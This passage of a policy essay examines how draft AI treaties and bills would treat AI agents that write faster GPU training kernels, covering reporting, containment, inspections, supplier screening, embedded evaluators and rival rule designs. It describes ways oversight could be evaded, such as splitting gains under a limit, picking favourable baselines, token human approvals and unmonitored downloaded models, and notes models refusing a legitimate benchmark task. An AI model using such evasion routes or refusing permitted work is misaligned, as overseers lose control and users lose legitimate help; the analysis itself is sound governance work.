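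**Who must notice the gain?** The hospital's administrator sees a lower bill, which could have many ordinary causes, such as the agent switching off idle machines or replacing badly written code. Under the drafts, the national agency tells researchers and organizations in neighboring fields what the restricted categories are, but a hospital would probably not be told.

The agent has much better information than the hospital, since it wrote the kernel and timed it. A kernel that used half the operations and reached 77 percent of the chip's peak rate would multiply two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices in about 0.09 milliseconds, while the usual method needs at least 0.138. A time that far below the limit means that the kernel is wrong or the method is new, and the harness has presumably checked that the kernel is correct. The supplier could have the agent flag such results, so it makes more sense to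 give the supplier, rather than the hospital, the duty to notice them.

The drafts don't specify who must report a discovery. Each state has to build a system for receiving reports, but neither draft sets a deadline or protects an organization that reports its own discovery. Whistleblower protections cover individuals who report violations or other extremely dangerous activities. A hospital that fears prosecution may quietly delete the kernel, or keep it and say nothing. It would be reasonable to require the hospital to report once the agent has flagged the result, and to promise not to punish it for the discovery if it does.

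Governments also have a reason to keep quiet. The agency must share its reports with the treaty's Research Controls division, where every member state has a representative, so a detailed report would reveal the new method to officials of rival countries. A vague report would protect the method but make it hard for the division to judge the danger.

The drafts are weakest on who must stop using the gain. They forbid Banned research and helping with it, but running a finished kernel on hospital scans is neither. The training rules don't help either, because runs smaller than 10²² FLOP need no approval, and eight H100s at 40 percent utilization take more than five weeks to complete that much computation. A duty to stop would have to come from the word "containment."

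A sensible national law would have the hospital go back to its old kernel until the agency decided. The hospital would lose about 77 chip-hours a day, or 2,300 if the decision took a month. That loss is small if the discovery is as serious as the drafters fear, but it would be much harder to justify if most reports turned out to concern harmless kernels.

Stopping one hospital could also leave copies of the code in the cloud provider's backups and the model supplier's logs, which both companies would need to lock or delete. The same model might find the method again when another hospital gives it the same task. A government can lock up a document with a bomb design in it, but to contain this discovery it would also have to keep the model from repeating the search.

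### After release

When Sakana announced the AI CUDA Engineer in February 2025, Lange and colleagues also released 30,615 of the system's kernels online, including the failures, along with timings and error messages. The license lets anyone copy and adapt them if they credit the source. There is no sign that any of the kernels is dangerous, but the release shows why a containment order would be hard to enforce once a system's output is public.

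Sakana can delete its own copy of the archive, but not other people's. It hoped developers would use the archive to train open models to write better kernels. Once someone has done that, deleting the files doesn't remove what the model has learned. Starting again is also cheap. Lange and colleagues put the model fees for the first version at $15 per kernel. An unusual kernel could take far longer to find, but anyone who has heard that it exists knows the search is worth trying.

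A takedown order could even make things worse. If one kernel in such an archive turned out to be restricted, it would be fairly well hidden among the other 30,614 until an order to remove it showed everyone which one it was. Nuclear officials face the same problem, and the Code of Federal Regulations bars people with access to secrets from confirming that something already in print is classified or accurate. The agency could instead order the removal of the whole archive, but that would also take away the harmless kernels people use.

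Under the nuclear rules, a leak doesn't automatically end secrecy, but officials consider how widely known information is before they classify it. Classifying a kernel that thousands of people have already downloaded would do little to keep it secret. The agency could still try to keep the kernel out of large training runs. Scher suggests that inspectors review the code used for training on monitored clusters and allow only methods that are already known or irrelevant to frontier AI. The review would need a cutoff date for what counts as known, because otherwise a developer could get a new method allowed by publishing it.

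## How compliance could be checked

To detect violations of a ban on kernel research, the agreement proposed by Scher and colleagues relies mainly on staying in touch with the people who have the skills to do it. American and Chinese officials would interview researchers who have worked on restricted topics or now work on closely related ones, and the researcher's own government could sit in to prevent misconduct. The agreement's Research Controls division would also keep track of where these people work. American and Chinese auditors would be on site at some organizations, particularly former AI laboratories and projects that outsiders can't easily tell apart from restricted research.

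Much of this has a precedent in nuclear arms control. International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors can interview plant operators when looking for undeclared material. The International Science and Technology Center, set up in 1994, kept former Soviet nuclear scientists in peaceful jobs.

Whistleblowers would report some of what officials miss. The draft bars states from retaliating against people who report violations in good faith, prevents confidentiality agreements from silencing them, and requires states to offer protection to them and their families. Scher and colleagues also mention cash rewards, but warn that these could look like paying citizens to betray their own countries.

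### How many people inspectors would have to follow

The plan depends on how many people can do the work. Scher and colleagues give estimates for several groups:

| Group | Estimate | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| People critical to frontier AI | Probably hundreds | Common belief, and an Amazon lab head who would trust fewer than 150 people with a huge computing budget |
| Technical staff of top AI companies | About 5,000 | Contributor lists for six models |
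| Employees of AI hardware companies | About 1 million | Company headcounts |
| People with basic technical AI knowledge | Millions or tens of millions | 8 million users of the model-sharing site Hugging Face, 4.8 million students of one online course |

The six contributor lists range from 168 names for the Chinese model Kimi K2 to 1,135 for Google's Gemini 1.5, and total 2,708. Scher and colleagues nearly doubled that total to allow for companies, such as Anthropic and xAI, that publish too little for a count of their contributors.

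If 5,000 people each had two one-day interviews a year, about 45 full-time interviewers could conduct them. The same schedule for Hugging Face's 8 million users would take more than 70,000 interviewers.

Kernel engineering used to belong near the top of the table because few people could write a fast kernel. With an AI optimizer, the operator needs to be able to describe the task and supply a harness, which far more people can do. It is hard to say how many more, because some of the best results still came from people who knew what to ask the agent, but 5,000 people is no longer a safe upper limit.

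### When software does the work

Sakana put the model fees for its AI CUDA Engineer at $5 to $15 per kernel, and each search took less than two hours on four GPUs. Sixteen H100s, the most the draft allows outside monitored facilities, could run 48 such searches a day, or about 17,500 a year. At $15 each, the annual fees would be about $260,000.

Those searches mostly had to beat plain PyTorch, and beating an expert's kernel takes longer. AVO took seven days to produce its attention kernel. The agents in Cursor and Nvidia's 2026 project worked on 235 problems for three weeks, an average of just over two hours of calendar time per problem. Even the longer searches don't need a large staff or a training run big enough to attract inspectors.

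Automation also removes potential witnesses. If everyone who knows about a banned project has a 1 percent chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance of at least one report is about 87 percent with 200 people (1 − 0.99²⁰⁰) and 3 percent with three. Scher and colleagues accept that a small effort with ordinary hardware might escape notice, but their example is research into alternatives to machine learning. Kernel optimization can now also be done by a small team with ordinary hardware, so it might escape notice too.

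The draft's short-notice inspections are better suited to finding large data centers than to catching an AI system's brief search for faster GPU kernels. The Executive Council has to agree unanimously to an inspection, the host country then has 24 hours to open the site, and no country has to accept more than 20 inspections a year. Nobody can move a data center in 24 hours, but a kernel search can start and finish in that time, so inspectors would have to look for the records it left behind.

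### What models could do by late 2026

Scher and colleagues wrote that inspectors can check much more easily whether someone is creating a new model than whether an existing one is doing dangerous work. This mattered less in August 2025, because existing models didn't obviously seem able to advance superintelligence research substantially. Evidence from late 2026 suggests that existing models now can, and that evidence is fairly strong for kernels.

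METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports a pilot experiment in which people had eight hours to speed up a script that fine-tunes a model, with help from one of two Claude models. People using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people using the older Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) draws on METR's evaluations of public models and concludes that the capabilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure as they improve.

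*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested whether models can choose good experiments. To separate this skill from programming, Jaffe and Sherburn had the model under test describe each experiment and a second model, always Claude Opus 4.8, write the code, run it and report back. The eight tasks included selecting training data and training language models. Each attempt could use one H100 for up to 40 hours. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same conditions, and the best attempt on each task set the standard.

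The score is the computing time an expert needs to reach a result divided by the time the model needs, so a model that takes 20 GPU-hours where the expert takes 40 scores 2. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.3, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37, at about a thirtieth of the experts' average cost per run. The tasks were easy to verify and gave quick feedback, so the score may overstate the models' ability. The models' final results, regardless of computing time, have improved steadily since 2023, while their efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

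The size of these experiments matters to inspectors as much as the score. An H100 running at its peak rate for 40 hours would complete about 1.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP, a seventieth of the 10²² FLOP at which the draft starts to require approval. Someone could complete a research project the size of TasteVal without coming near any of the limits on training.

The broadest evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025. According to *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), METR would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times the old pace, and guesses that AI causes perhaps 80 percent of the current speed-up.

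Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out what this would mean for the researchers themselves. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment. Better methods are only one source of progress, alongside larger training runs, so for overall progress to double, methods have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast. Finding better methods takes both labor L and computing power for experiments C. If the two matter equally, the pace is proportional to

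L^½ × C^½.

With the same C, doubling the pace takes four times as much labor, and tripling it takes nine times. Cotra settles on about ten because the easiest improvements are already gone. Anthropic's staff informally estimate their own speed-up at about twelve.

With a tenfold speedup, a team of 15 could do a year's work in about five weeks, which would make headcounts a poor guide to what a group can achieve. That figure probably overstates the danger from a small hidden team, which would lack the enormous numbers of chips that Anthropic's researchers have for running models and testing ideas. It also comes from a rough model built on an uncertain estimate. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR's doubling shrinks to 1.4 times when the comparison includes models from other companies.

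There are more general reasons for doubt. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the length of tasks that models complete 80 percent of the time, as extrapolated from public benchmarks, with internal data from OpenAI and Google. The extrapolated tasks are 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as Google's. Models also do worse where success is a matter of judgment. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

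These objections have merit for AI research as a whole, but much less for kernel work. A harness can check a kernel's output and time it in minutes, which makes kernel work a nearly ideal task for current models. The drafters' assumption about August 2025 has therefore failed first in kernel work, whether or not the estimates for Anthropic are accurate.

Inspectors who can no longer count on interviews can still look for evidence at the model supplier that handles the requests, on the machines that time the candidate kernels, in any results the operator may publish, and in the code of the training run where the kernel is eventually used.

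### The company that supplies the model

A company that runs a model on its own servers can read an operator's requests, as many already do to catch, for example, attempts to make biological weapons. A long kernel search is easier to recognize than a single question because it produces many versions of the same function. But Scher and colleagues doubt whether this monitoring is comprehensive, and whether it would stay reliable as models improve.

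Requests for faster GPU code are common and nearly always innocent, unlike requests about weapons, which are rare and suspicious. Suppose a supplier handles a million requests for GPU code a day, of which 100 are for banned kernels. A filter that catches 99 percent of the banned requests and wrongly flags 1 percent of the others would flag about 10,100 a day, and only 99 of those would be for banned kernels.

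Software can do a second round of checking. Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI auditor examine the transcripts and logs of each of their more than 900 model runs for cheating, then confirmed by hand whatever it flagged. A supplier would have far more traffic to check, and a restricted improvement is harder to define than cheating on a known task. Stricter models would also refuse some legitimate work. Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 both refused one of the eight tasks in TasteVal, a legitimate benchmark.

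Suppliers can't monitor models that people run on their own chips. The kernel-writing model Kevin-32B takes up 64 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, so it fits in the memory of a single H100. Nobody can recall a model that people have downloaded, so monitoring by suppliers becomes less useful as downloadable models improve.

The largest suppliers of these systems also have the most to gain from faster training. Screening by Google, OpenAI or Anthropic might catch a customer breaking the limits, but it would leave each company to police its own engineers.

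### Assessors inside the companies

Two of these companies have begun giving outsiders internal access. In October 2026, Anthropic gave six METR employees access similar to its own staff's, and compared them to the examiners regulators station in banks. According to Anthropic's "An update on independent evaluators", the company can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI announced similar arrangements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, which test or study AI models. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays, according to its "Our first phase of embedded assessments".

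METR's study of Anthropic's research speed gives an idea of what such access can achieve. A small team spent 11 weeks on it and interviewed about 15 employees, according to Lorica. METR's description, quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), lists internal data on training methods, computing power and the scores of unreleased models. The team did not have unrestricted access to the models or Anthropic's internal systems.

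Even with all this, METR could only narrow the speed-up to a range of 1.3 to 3. At least for kernels, an auditor under a treaty would have the simpler task of finding out whether anyone at the audited organization is running an optimizer on training code, and what it has found. Job records and code changes would show much of this if the auditor could read them freely.

This arrangement has already produced one useful disagreement. After seeing a private version of Anthropic's August risk report, METR agreed that the company's July models posed little catastrophic risk. But METR also found it plausible that the models had crossed the company's own early warning threshold (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026). An outsider with only the public version would have had much less information to judge by.

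Secrecy is the main obstacle to turning this into an inspection system. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to remove information that could speed up other AI developers. METR kept the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material, which would be worth copying. But METR doesn't build frontier models, whereas the draft's auditors would come from the American and Chinese governments. A Chinese official at Anthropic could see the information the company had kept from its competitors, and an American official could do the same at a Chinese laboratory.

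The current arrangements are also voluntary. Scher and colleagues cite the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission as a stronger precedent. It places two resident inspectors in every commercial nuclear plant, and the plant's owner can't choose them or end the arrangement.

### The test machines

A language model can guess that a kernel will be fast, but someone still has to run it on the right kind of chip to find out. In monitored facilities, the draft agreement would allow on-site inspectors, tamper-proof cameras and power measurements. Operators would declare what their chips are doing, and the agreement's technical body could rerun some of the declared work to check the declarations.

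A kernel search would probably show a different pattern of chip use from training. AutoKernel compiles and tests a new version about every 90 seconds, so its chip alternates between short bursts of work and waiting, while a training run keeps thousands of chips busy for weeks. Inspectors who noticed the pattern could ask for the logs. The pattern alone would prove little, because tuning a weather model produces it too.

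Other tools in the draft were designed to limit training on many chips, which needs fast connections between them. One proposal is to link chips with cables that are fast enough for running a model but too slow for training one. A kernel test often needs only one chip, so slow cables wouldn't affect it.

The larger gap is that nobody monitors hardware below the 16-chip limit. Both Sakana's searches and TasteVal's experiments fit well within that limit. Lowering it to a single chip would bring universities, small companies and the hospital with eight H100s under inspection, and would still miss work on gaming cards. Checking test machines is therefore useful mainly for companies that already operate large monitored clusters.

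### Publication

Reading what people publish is the least invasive check. Officials can follow conference papers, public code and new kernel library releases without entering a building or reading private messages. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments could begin with publication and funding, because most researchers want to obey the law and keep their jobs.

This check is better at slowing the spread of a gain than at discovering one. A published kernel helps every developer with the same chip, not just the company that wrote it. If officials can keep a restricted method out of the common libraries, they prevent most of the benefit to other developers, even if they never learn who else found the method.

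A ban on publishing would make publications less informative, since violators would have strong reason to stay silent. Competition already keeps many training methods secret, as Anthropic's redactions show. The estimate of 5,000 researchers also relies on developers who chose to list their contributors. If they stopped, inspectors would find it harder to decide whom to interview.

### The code of a declared training run

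A faster training kernel matters only when someone uses it to train a model. At that point inspectors can examine the code, and they don't need to know whether an engineer or an AI agent wrote it.

Under the treaty that accompanies *If Anyone Builds It*, a state must submit all the training code and an estimate of the total operations before starting a training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. The agency's staff get supervised access to the data. They can monitor the run, ask for copies of the partly trained model and order a pause if they see worrying capabilities. The November agreement by Scher and colleagues adds a comparison with approved methods. They would treat a new method in the code as evidence that restricted research had taken place.

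For kernels, the comparison could start by matching the files used in a training run against approved versions. Inspectors would only have to study the files that differ. This is much less work than reviewing everything an optimizer produces, since a search may try hundreds of kernels and a training run uses only the best ones.

Inspectors would also need to know that the submitted code is the code that ran. One indication is how long the run took. If the run from the first section should take about 29 days with approved kernels but finished in 23, the developer would have to explain the difference. This check only works for large gains, because a 1 percent gain would save seven hours, which could just as well come from fewer hardware failures.

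Rerunning part of the training is a more sensitive check. Inspectors could take two copies of the model saved an hour apart, start from the earlier one and try to reproduce the later one with the declared code. Repeating one hour of a 29-day run adds about 0.14 percent to the computing it requires. A different kernel often rounds differently, which would produce small differences in the result. But many GPU programs vary slightly from one run to the next even when the code is the same, so the developer would first have to make them exactly repeatable, which usually slows them down. The check would also miss some kernel changes because they don't affect rounding.

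These checks give the agency a copy of a developer's most valuable code. The book treaty limits the danger by forbidding the agency to share information about a declared run unless it finds a violation, but that may not reassure developers when the agency answers to rival governments.

The check does not cover runs below 10²² FLOP, because they need no approval. Sixteen H100s at 40 percent utilization perform that many operations in about 18 days, so a small laboratory could train one model after another with kernels that no official has seen. Each model would be small by current standards, but small models are enough to test many research ideas.

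The check also misses kernels used only to run finished models, since nobody submits training code for those. Inspectors at a monitored facility could ask about such kernels when operators declare what their chips are doing.

For runs that need approval, the hardest practical problem is that ordinary software keeps changing. If a training program depends on 100 outside components and each is updated once a month, inspectors face more than three changes a day on average. Compilers make this worse, because a new version can generate different kernels from the same training code. Inspectors would have to approve particular versions of both the code and the compiler, along with any settings an autotuner may choose when the program starts.

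Freezing the software for each run would keep the comparison manageable, but it would also delay fixes for bugs and security holes. The book treaty lets the agency approve a set of small modifications in advance. It doesn't specify whether replacing one kernel with a faster one is a small modification, and an official could easily think so, since the resulting model is the same apart from rounding. An overworked agency might also fail to decide in time, and the treaty counts 30 days without an answer as approval of the run unless the agency gives notice that it needs longer.

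## Ways to write the rule for automated tools

A developer declares a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP on 1,000 H100s, which should take 29 days. The evening before it starts, an engineer sets a coding agent to work on the training code. By morning the agent has a kernel that cuts the run's time by 8 percent, or about 56 hours (56,000 chip-hours), without changing the number of operations.

Whether the developer may use the kernel depends on how legislators or treaty negotiators write the rule. The table applies five possible rules to the case, with 5 percent as an example size limit.

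| Rule | Who decides | On what evidence | How fast | May the developer use the kernel? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exempt kernels and compilers | An inspector, afterward | Operation count and a comparison of outputs | No delay | Yes |
| Restrict gains above 5 percent | The treaty's technical body | Old and new kernel timed side by side | Days | Only with permission |
| Allow only approved code | The treaty's technical body | The kernel's code | 30 days or more | After approval |
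| License optimizers or screen requests | The model supplier, under a regulator's rules | Requests and search logs | Seconds for a filter, longer for an appeal | The search may never start |
| Ban automated AI research | A prosecutor and a court | Records of what people chose or approved | Months | Not if the agent worked on its own |

Anthony Aguirre argues in *Keep the Future Human* that a prohibition needs a crisp definition and practical verification and enforcement. Each of the five rules has trouble meeting at least one of these requirements.

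### Exempting kernels and compilers

Kernels can be sped up only so far, so negotiators can allow for the gains in advance by tightening the limit on chips. Lowering the cap on unmonitored clusters from 16 H100s to about 14.7 would offset an 8 percent saving. Inspectors can count chips more easily than they can track kernels, which are text files that anyone can copy. Exempting kernel work would also leave weather forecasters and chemists free to improve the kernels they share with AI developers. Scher and colleagues list lost benefits and leaked secrets among the drawbacks of their agreement, and an exemption would reduce both.

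The main drawback is that companies would relabel other work as kernel work. The expert redesign of Muon, for example, looked like a kernel task but cut the procedure's operations by 22 percent. A safer exemption would cover only kernels that carry out the same operations as before and give the same results apart from rounding. The agent's kernel would qualify, though it wouldn't if the agent had saved its 8 percent with a method that needs fewer operations.

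Number formats complicate this test. Suppose the agent got part of its gain by switching some multiplications from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers. The treaty that accompanies *If Anyone Builds It* counts the higher of the actual operations and their 16-bit equivalent, so the recorded total would not fall. But the results would differ by more than usual, and officials would have to choose a tolerance, as designers of evaluation harnesses do.

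Supporters of a broad ban also object that faster kernels let researchers run more experiments, some of which lead to methods that need fewer operations. No definition can fix this problem. Defenders of the exemption can reply that the treaty would still restrict those methods, but that reply holds only if inspectors can find the methods.

### Restricting gains above a set size

With a limit based on effect, officials would not have to decide whether the agent did research. The same test would apply to kernels written by engineers and by agents, and most compiler updates would fall well below 5 percent. This kind of limit also fits the drafters' purpose, because they object to cheaper training however it comes about.

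Someone has to measure the gain, and there can be many accurate figures for the gain from a single kernel. If the operation the agent worked on took up 20 percent of the running time, then by Amdahl's law the new kernel must be 1.67 times as fast as the old one to cut the total running time by 8 percent.

| Comparison | Gain |
|---|---|
| New kernel against plain PyTorch, if the old kernel was already three times as fast as PyTorch | 5 times as fast |
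| New kernel against the old one | 67 percent faster |
| Training throughput | 8.7 percent higher |
| Training time | 8 percent shorter |
| Training time, against a new library release that already saves 5 percent | 3.2 percent shorter |
| Training FLOP | No change |

A developer could truthfully report the figures at the top of this table to investors and those at the bottom to inspectors. The choice of baseline alone can bring the kernel under the 5 percent limit. The measured improvement also depends on the chip. Nvidia's H200 has the same peak arithmetic rate as the H100 but about 43 percent more memory bandwidth. If the kernel saves time by moving less data, its 8 percent improvement would shrink to a little under 6 percent on the H200, other things being equal. The developer could also stay under the limit by introducing the improvement in two steps of 4.1 percent each.

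Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) already applies an effect-based threshold for automated research to the company itself. Anthropic meets the threshold if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if it "observe[s] or expect[s]" AI to improve at double the normal rate, plausibly in large part because of automation. Doubling means two years of normal progress in one. In the policy's example, computing power and methods each improve threefold in a normal year, a combined factor of 9, so a year at double the rate would bring a factor of 81.

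By that measure, the 8 percent kernel is minor. A developer would need about 26 such gains in a year, on top of normal progress, to supply the extra factor of 9. A run that starts at 40 percent utilization has room for only about 11 such gains before every arithmetic unit is busy all the time.

The threshold has already caused a dispute over measurement. Anthropic's public risk report in August put the acceleration at "less than a factor of 2". *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR, which had seen the private version, calculated that its figures implied 1.97. The public statement was literally true, but METR thought it understated the acceleration, and readers couldn't tell from it whether the figure was 1.2 or 1.97. Most of the researchers involved, at METR and Anthropic, leaned toward thinking the company had not crossed the threshold by mid-July.

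On November 10, Anthropic stated in an amended stock-market filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on the models it expects to build and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. A day earlier, it had written, with some uncertainty, that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because the earlier one is about a single model and the later one is about the company's whole research effort.

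Investors and inspectors still give a company opposite incentives. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads the filing to mean that the company's business plan is built around AI that improves AI, and that the company would lose to its rivals without it. A company in that position gains from telling investors that AI is speeding up its research. If that speed-up triggered restrictions, the company would gain from telling inspectors the opposite.

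The understatement METR saw in the August report fits this pattern, but it doesn't show that Anthropic meant to mislead anyone. The company also made the unflattering disclosure to investors that it had once noticed a significant acceleration only afterward. But outsiders can't check the expectation behind its November decision, because the company's redactions kept METR from publishing forecasts for future models. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

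A kernel's speed is much easier to measure than a company's rate of progress. Inspectors could run the old and new kernels for an hour each on the developer's own chips, using the same stretch of training. They would need to set a fixed baseline in advance, such as the code the developer used on the day the treaty took effect, so that two successive gains of 4.1 percent would count as a gain of about 8 percent. The treaty could also require developers to give investors the same figure as inspectors. Developers would then invite restrictions if they overstated the gain and lose money if they understated it.

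Because nobody can measure a kernel until it exists, a limit based on measuring kernels can keep one out of a training run but can't stop an agent from finding it.

### Allowing only approved code

Under the November agreement, large training runs could use only techniques on an approved list, and negotiators could explicitly extend that list to kernels and compilers. Inspectors already need the training code to check a declared run, so they could also check whether each file matches an approved version, which is a yes-or-no question. Developers would have to make the case for a new kernel, rather than officials having to prove it dangerous.

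If kernels followed the 30-day timetable for declared runs in *If Anyone Builds It*, a developer in the 8 percent case who waited for approval would spend 30 days to save 56 hours and finish almost four weeks late. It would do better to start with the old kernel and use the new one for the next run. A developer that trains models back to back all year would lose about a month of the gain, or a twelfth of the first year's total. The delay could be longer, because the agency can extend the 30 days as often as it likes unless a state appeals.

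Supporters of a ban may see that delay as an advantage. Critics can point out that the rule would reach well beyond the big laboratories. The approval requirement starts at 10²² FLOP. A run of that size takes about 7,000 chip-hours on H100s at 40 percent utilization and costs $14,000 to $21,000 at $2 to $3 per chip-hour. Many university groups can afford that, but they have no compliance staff to prepare a submission for each new compiler version.

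If the agency published every kernel it approved, it would give everyone the fastest ones. It could instead publish only digital fingerprints of the files, which would let inspectors check for a match without revealing the code. Each developer would then have to get its own kernels approved.

The agency would have little to judge in kernels that do the same arithmetic faster, so it could approve the whole class in advance, subject to a test of operations and outputs. The agent's kernel could then go into the run on the first morning. This would be close to an exemption, except that inspectors would have the code.

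### Licensing the tools or screening requests

The rules described so far apply after the agent has succeeded. A regulator could act earlier by licensing optimizers, or by requiring model suppliers to refuse or log requests to speed up AI training. Few companies supply the strongest models, and a supplier's filter could flag the agent's first request within seconds.

That filter would have to guess the purpose of a piece of GPU code from the code itself. A matrix multiplication kernel for molecular simulation can look just like one for a language model. Scientists would get refusals for ordinary work or have to explain their projects to a company before they could improve their own programs.

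Refusals would also waste some electricity. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, so the 56,000 chip-hours in the example would use at most 39 megawatt-hours, slightly less than four American households use in a year. That is trivial for one run, but a million H100s doing similar work all year would save about 490 gigawatt-hours. Without a cap on training, developers would probably use much of the saved electricity for more training. Under a treaty that limits the operations in each run, more of the saving would reduce total electricity use, so the energy argument against refusals is stronger once the other restrictions are in place.

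Open-source compilers are the hardest case for licensing. Nobody controls all the copies of LLVM or Triton, and many contributors have no employer who could apply for a license for them. Regulators could exempt autotuners by excluding tools that only choose among options people wrote down. But a general coding agent can rewrite an algorithm, so it would still need a license, even though programmers also use it for unrelated work such as websites and payroll software.

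Logging does less damage. The scientist gets the kernel, and the supplier keeps a record that investigators can consult if a declared run finishes suspiciously early. Suppliers would end up holding many of other companies' trade secrets, so access to the logs would need tight rules. Requiring developers to disclose their use of AI would be less restrictive still. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, proposed in October that firms tell the US government how they use AI to develop new models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*). The developer in the example could use its kernel at once and report it.

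Screening would also widen the lead of a company such as Google or Anthropic if it had to refuse customers who wanted faster training kernels but could keep writing such kernels for itself. The AI researcher Jeremy Howard, quoted by Willison (2026), made a similar complaint about Anthropic's use of its own top model. He suggested that, if the goal is a slowdown, the laboratory with the best model shouldn't use it for frontier research but everyone else may. He argued that the frontier would then stand still "by definition", but the second-best laboratory could use the model to overtake the first. His complaint about unequal rules is still sound, and any duty to refuse should also bind a supplier's own engineers.

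### Banning automated AI research

The broadest option is to forbid AI systems from doing AI research, whatever they find. The argument for this is that each improvement can help AI systems find the next. An 8 percent saving is modest, but the developer can use it to run more agents that look for further savings. A regulator who judges each kernel separately may find every one harmless and so fail to stop this process. Scher and colleagues want to halt progress before AI can automate AI research, because they think substantially superhuman AI could follow within months or a few years.

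More than 1,000 employees of frontier AI developers signed an open letter in July asking the US government to support international work on tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) think domestic rules could come first. They argue that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, which would have weaker models to learn from and less to steal.

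ControlAI, a nonprofit that warns of extinction from superintelligence, has proposed the most detailed ban. The Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced its draft, the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, in the British Parliament in September 2026. The bill would make it a crime to engage intentionally in "automated AI research and development". Individuals could face life in prison, and companies could be fined £18 million or 10 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. The definition includes optimizing AI systems, "their components" or the computing infrastructure used to train them, so it seems to cover optimizing a training kernel.

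The ban applies only to AI systems that act with "material autonomy", meaning that the system determines or materially influences the designs or methods of the research, and no person specified or approved them before each material stage. Nvidia's AVO agent appears to meet this definition, since it explored more than 500 directions in seven days, about one every 20 minutes, and nobody intervened. But it kept only 40 versions, roughly one every four hours. If each kept version counts as a stage, engineers working in shifts could approve them all and stay within the law.

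The bill's section on dangerous capabilities disregards human involvement that is "nominal or perfunctory". Its section on automated research has no such wording, so a quick click might count as approval. Adding the phrase would prevent that, but courts would then have to decide how much an engineer must understand before approving a kernel.

An engineer who found the 8 percent kernel by hand would not fall under this section. Critics can fairly call that arbitrary, since the training run gets the same benefit. Supporters can answer that they are worried about the pace, because an engineer might need weeks for each kernel, while agents can work on hundreds at once.

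Someone like the hospital administrator who only wanted lower computing costs would probably lack the required intent. The bill would also create a self-reporting system so that people who had taken prescribed precautions could report accidental discoveries without fear of prosecution. Neither treaty draft offers that protection.

*A Narrow Path*, an earlier plan from ControlAI, has a simpler condition, which is that AIs may not improve other AIs. In an online discussion of the plan, a critic suspected that this condition would be either too unpopular to adopt or too weak to be useful. Supporters replied that it covers only "found systems", meaning AI produced by mathematical optimization rather than code written by people. Another commenter observed that this includes nearly every useful AI system, including ChatGPT. An agent that optimizes a kernel is a found system, but it improves code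 that trains a model, and it is debatable whether that counts as improving another AI.

Sobel argues on PoliticsHome that nobody could control a superintelligence built with anything like current methods, so it would threaten even the country that built it. The bill has little chance of becoming law. Pinsent Masons notes in *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* that bills from individual members very rarely do. Figueiredo (2026) reports in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* that the British government won't support the bill but is "exploring" narrower measures.

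In the United States, Representative Ro Khanna plans a bill to ban recursively self-improving models until federal safeguards exist and a new agency approves the activity. Stan (2026), in *'Civilizational extinction risk'*, reports that independent auditors would sit in every frontier laboratory and answer to the agency. Khanna had shared only a summary by late September, so it isn't clear whether an agent that writes a faster kernel would count as a model improving itself. The bill from Sanders and Casar would pause advanced AI development as a whole, so the declared run might never start. Violators could face up to 20 years in prison in some cases, as Cappelletti reported.

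In *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, Lorica (2026), who is wary of new AI regulation in general, doubts that anyone has defined self-improvement well enough to ban it. He asks whether a coding agent that improves a training pipeline would count, and whether it matters if the agent runs the experiments and selects the best results. The case of the 8 percent kernel fits both descriptions. ControlAI's test of autonomy is a serious attempt at an answer, but it depends on paperwork that a developer controls.

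Salib (2026) argues in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* that an AI system able to improve itself would have the same reasons as people to fear more capable systems. He concludes that self-improvement may be less likely than is assumed in most models, and that regulators should pay more attention to other risks. The argument is weak for kernels, because agents write them when operators tell them to, and a faster kernel doesn't change the model's goals.

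Some proposals would slow automated research without forbidding it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, set out principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He wants developers to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build the next one, and he also suggested that governments should be able to block training or releases. David Sacks, a White House adviser, called the plan regulatory capture, meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain. AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026) covers both positions in its summary of reporting by Axios.

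A pause of that kind wouldn't affect the agent in the example if it ran on a model that was already four months old. It would keep developers' research agents slightly out of date. If models' efficiency at choosing experiments keeps doubling every three months, a 90-day pause would leave those agents one doubling behind.

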